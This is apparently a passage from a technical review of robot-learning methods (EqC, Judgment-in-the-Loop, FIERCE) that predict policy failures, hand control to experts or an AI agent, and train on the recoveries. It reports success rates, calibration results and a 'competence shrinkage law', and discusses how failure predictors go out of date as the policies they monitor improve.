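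In the reported models, C is 3.6 at the start, 1.6 halfway and 0.4 four fifths of the way along. If the measured values at these points are 3.8, 2.1 and 0.6, the differences are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is 0.3, above the threshold of 0.2 the group used for learning on real robots. An alarm requires several high scores in a row.

In simulated tasks, EqC's score detected 77.9% of failures, with false alarms on 8.5% of successful runs. Diff-DAgger, an earlier method that uses the policy's training loss as its warning signal, detected 61.3%, with false alarms on 10.2%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for EqC and 0.84 for Diff-DAgger. Diff-DAgger's signal reached 0.89 when the group applied it to the EqC policy, so more than half of the gain came from changing the policy. The test pooled ordinary scenes with scenes in which the camera, the lighting or the robot's starting position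 had changed. Some of these changes cause far more failures than others, so a detector can score well partly by recognising the change.

Like most detectors for generative policies, the score measures agreement with demonstrations, not success. There is stronger evidence for its value in choosing training data. When the alarm sounds, an expert takes over and completes the recovery, and the policy later trains on these recoveries together with the original demonstrations. This is a form of DAgger, a 2011 method in which experts correct a robot in situations its own actions produced.

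The group tested this with two robot arms that had to stack blocks in a given order or fold a garment. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 20 trials each.

| Who or what triggered the takeover | Block stacking | Garment folding |
|---|---|---|
| No recoveries yet | 0% | 30% |
| A skilled operator | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Diff-DAgger's signal | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| EqC's signal | 96.7% | 98.3% |

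EqC needed only 30 recoveries for the blocks and 12 for the garment. The operator comparison is the most informative because only the trigger changed, while the starting policy and amount of data stayed the same. The Diff-DAgger robots had a different policy, so the signal alone may not explain their lower scores.

In a further test, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, replaced the human expert. It had first practised folding the garment on the real robot, including from half-folded positions. After the policy trained on six of the agent's recoveries, its success rate rose from 30% to 100%, but this was a single training run tested in only 20 trials.

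### Judgment-in-the-Loop: handing over and taking back control

*Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces Judgment-in-the-Loop (JiL), which hands control to an expert only for the difficult stretch of a task, because having the expert do the rest of the task would take too much of its time. The usual controller is a *world action model*, a policy built on a video-generating network that has learned how scenes change. It is fast but often fails in unfamiliar scenes. The expert is again an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which is slower but more reliable.

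To decide between them, the group adds a *judgment token*, an extra input position in the policy's network. The token receives the policy's information about the scene and the planned movements, but the rest of the network receives nothing from the token, so the movements do not change. A small network turns the token's output into q, the probability that the policy will complete the task alone. This takes 1.6 milliseconds per plan.

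People or programs label only the outcome of each training run. At each step, the token is trained to predict a mixture of that outcome and its own predictions at later steps, an approach from reinforcement learning called *temporal-difference learning*. A predictor trained on its own predictions can reinforce what it has memorised, so the group splits the training scenes into two halves and takes the targets for each half from a predictor trained on the other.

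The average gap between stated and observed success rates was 3.1 percentage points over 5,000 simulated runs, compared with 8.7 points without the split. Four other monitors, including SAFE and Sentinel's STAC, had gaps of 16 to 28 points, but their scores were not designed as probabilities, so this comparison favours the token.

The group also set each monitor to raise false alarms on 15% of successful runs. The token then missed 13.8% of failures and SAFE missed 33.6%. This test was easier than it looks, because the policy succeeded in 78% of ordinary scenes but 2% of scenes with randomised clutter and lighting. If the runs were split evenly between the two, a detector that flagged every randomised scene, plus enough randomly chosen ordinary ones to reach 15% false alarms, would miss about 16% of failures.

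Another test removes this shortcut by comparing two plans from the same simulated state, one that succeeded and one that failed. The token gave the successful plan the higher probability in 86.7% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 74.3% for SAFE. Its prediction evidently depends on the planned movements as well as the scene.

During a task, the robot hands over when q falls below a threshold and takes control back when q rises above a second, slightly higher threshold. The gap prevents rapid switching. The table gives success rates for Fast-WAM, one of the three world action models in the study, on 50 simulated two-armed tasks and on three tasks with a real arm: sweeping up litter, tidying a table and stacking blocks.

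| Controller | Share of plans from the agent | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World action model alone | 0% | 39.8% | 44.0% |
| Best rival handover method | 30% | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| JiL | 30% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| Agent alone | 100% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| World action model after training on takeovers | 0% | 63.4% | 68.7% |

With JiL's handovers, a simulated task took 31 seconds on average, compared with 95 for the agent alone. JiL called the agent for 30% of plans and prevented 57.6% of the policy's failures, while calling the agent at random for the same share of plans prevented 16.3%.

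The group set the threshold to use up the 30% budget, but a calibrated q would also make it possible to apply the cost rule. If a failure costs 10, a call costs 1 and the agent succeeds 89% of the time, the robot would hand over when q is below about 79%. However, the calibration test covered only runs without takeovers, so it is unclear how accurate q is in positions reached by the agent. The robot needs q there to decide when to take back control.

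### The competence shrinkage law

The last row of the table shows what the policy gained from training on the agent's successful takeovers. Success on the hardest simulated conditions was 42.4% with this data, compared with 27.8% when the group used the same amount of data from complete runs by the agent.

But training on recoveries can damage skills that the policy already had. Li and colleagues describe this trade-off with a *competence shrinkage law*:

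change in success rate = (1 − α)(c − p).

Here p is the original policy's probability of success, α is the share of training data that preserves its old behaviour, and c is the success rate of a policy that used only the behaviour learned from recoveries. If α is 0.75 and c is 0.6, the success rate rises by 12.5 percentage points on a task with p = 0.1 and falls by 7.5 on a task with p = 0.9. All success rates move towards c, so the differences between tasks shrink.

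The law follows from assuming that the retrained policy succeeds with probability αp + (1 − α)c, then subtracting p. The paper's results partly test whether a neural network behaves like such a mixture. When the group used the retrained policy everywhere, success rose by 42.7 percentage points on conditions where the original policy had averaged 3.1%, and fell by 24.6 points where it had averaged 90.8%.

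A straight line through these two results crosses zero at about 59% and has a slope of −0.77. The overall gain implies a change of about 2 points for the conditions in between, which is close to the line, so the linear shape fits. But α was 0.75 in this experiment, and with that value the formula gives a slope of only −0.25 and rules out any gain above 25 points. The old data preserved far less of the old behaviour than the formula implies.

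Li and colleagues' remedy, which does not depend on the exact slope, is to keep the original policy and its judgment token unchanged and use the retrained copy only when the original has low confidence. Success on the tasks the original had mastered then fell by 0.4 points instead of 24.6, and 92% of the gain under the hardest conditions remained. Two more rounds of takeovers and training raised the overall success rate only from 63.4% to 66.6%.

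### FIERCE: predicted failure as a penalty

EqC and JiL imitate recoveries, whereas *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted failure directly in deep RL. It starts with a small policy trained on demonstrations, some of them by a large VLA policy, and improves it through practice on a real robot. A large network called the *evaluator*, needed only during training, supplies two scores. The progress score measures how far the task has advanced, based on the camera recordings. The risk score estimates the chance that the robot will eventually fail if it carries out its planned movements.

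The two can disagree. Pushing a crooked plug towards a socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back looks like a step backwards and may save the attempt. For each stretch of movement, the reward is roughly

reward = outcome + a · (progress after − progress before) − b · risk − time cost.

The outcome term applies only at the end of a run and comes from an independent check. The constants a and b weight the change in progress and the risk. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. Leaving out the time cost, a push that raises progress from 0.6 to 0.7 with a risk of 0.8 earns 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Pulling back, which lowers progress from 0.6 to 0.5 with a risk of 0.2, earns −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. Pulling back therefore earns more, but the push would earn more without the risk penalty.

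The group tested FIERCE on a real Franka arm that had to put a peg in a hole and stack cups, with 300 practice runs for each task.

| Policy | Peg in hole | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy, demonstrations only | 30% | 38% |
| Large VLA policy (π₀.₅), adapted to the task | 78% | 82% |
| RL with progress scores from Robometer, an earlier evaluator | 80% | 86% |
| FIERCE without the risk penalty | 82% | 88% |
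| FIERCE | 91% | 93% |

The small policy also reacts in about 22 milliseconds, compared with 94 for the large one. But each result comes from a single training run, and Tan and colleagues do not fully report how many test trials they ran, so a difference of 5 to 9 points may be partly due to chance.

The risk score was only moderately accurate. On simulated tasks that the evaluator had not trained on, the score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 over complete runs and 0.69 halfway through. The penalty still seems to have helped, perhaps because a training signal that is often wrong can move the policy in a useful direction on average.

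The group removes the evaluator after training, which makes the trained robot fast but unable to estimate its own chances of success. FIERCE therefore uses self-assessment only to increase competency, and a supervisor would need a separate method to find the limits of that competency.

### When the policy changes, the predictor may go out of date

A failure predictor learns from the runs of one policy. If engineers then train the policy to lower its predicted risk, the predictor misses a growing share of the remaining failures. Suppose a robot fails in 30 of 100 runs and its predictor catches 24 of those failures. Training eliminates 20 of the 24 kinds of failure it caught, but only one of the six it missed. The robot now fails in only nine of 100 runs, but the predictor catches just four of those failures, or 44%, down from 80%.

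The policy may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors. If jerky movements preceded most failures in the training data, penalizing predicted risk rewards smooth movements, even those that put the peg in the wrong place. Even if the policy doesn't exploit these errors, FIERCE's risk score can become too pessimistic as the policy improves, because the score assumes that the current policy will control the rest of the run.

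Tan and colleagues therefore retrain the evaluator on recent runs between rounds of policy training. When they instead stopped updating it after its first adaptation to the task, final success fell from 91% to 83% for the peg and from 93% to 89% for the cups. An out-of-date evaluator could explain the drop, but the frozen evaluator also learned from fewer runs, and there was again only one training run per condition. They measured the policy's success, not the evaluator's accuracy, and acknowledge that they have not established whether the evaluator stays calibrated when the policy changes.

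No published test appears to track a predictor's accuracy while a policy trains against it. JiL largely avoids the problem by freezing the original policy together with its judgment token, and by training another judge in each round on runs of the combined system. EqC trains its policy and its alarm as one network but doesn't reward a low alarm score, so the pressure to lower the score is weaker. Training on added recoveries from a situation could still lower the score there before the policy can handle it. Zhang and colleagues leave calibration under repeated updates to future work.

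Handovers also make a predictor harder to check. Once the helper takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have failed, so the records don't show which handovers were necessary. Engineers need some runs in which the robot continues even when the predictor gives it a low chance of success, preferably in simulation or where failure would do little harm. Repeating these runs after every policy update, with a second predictor not used in training, would show whether the forecasts are still accurate.
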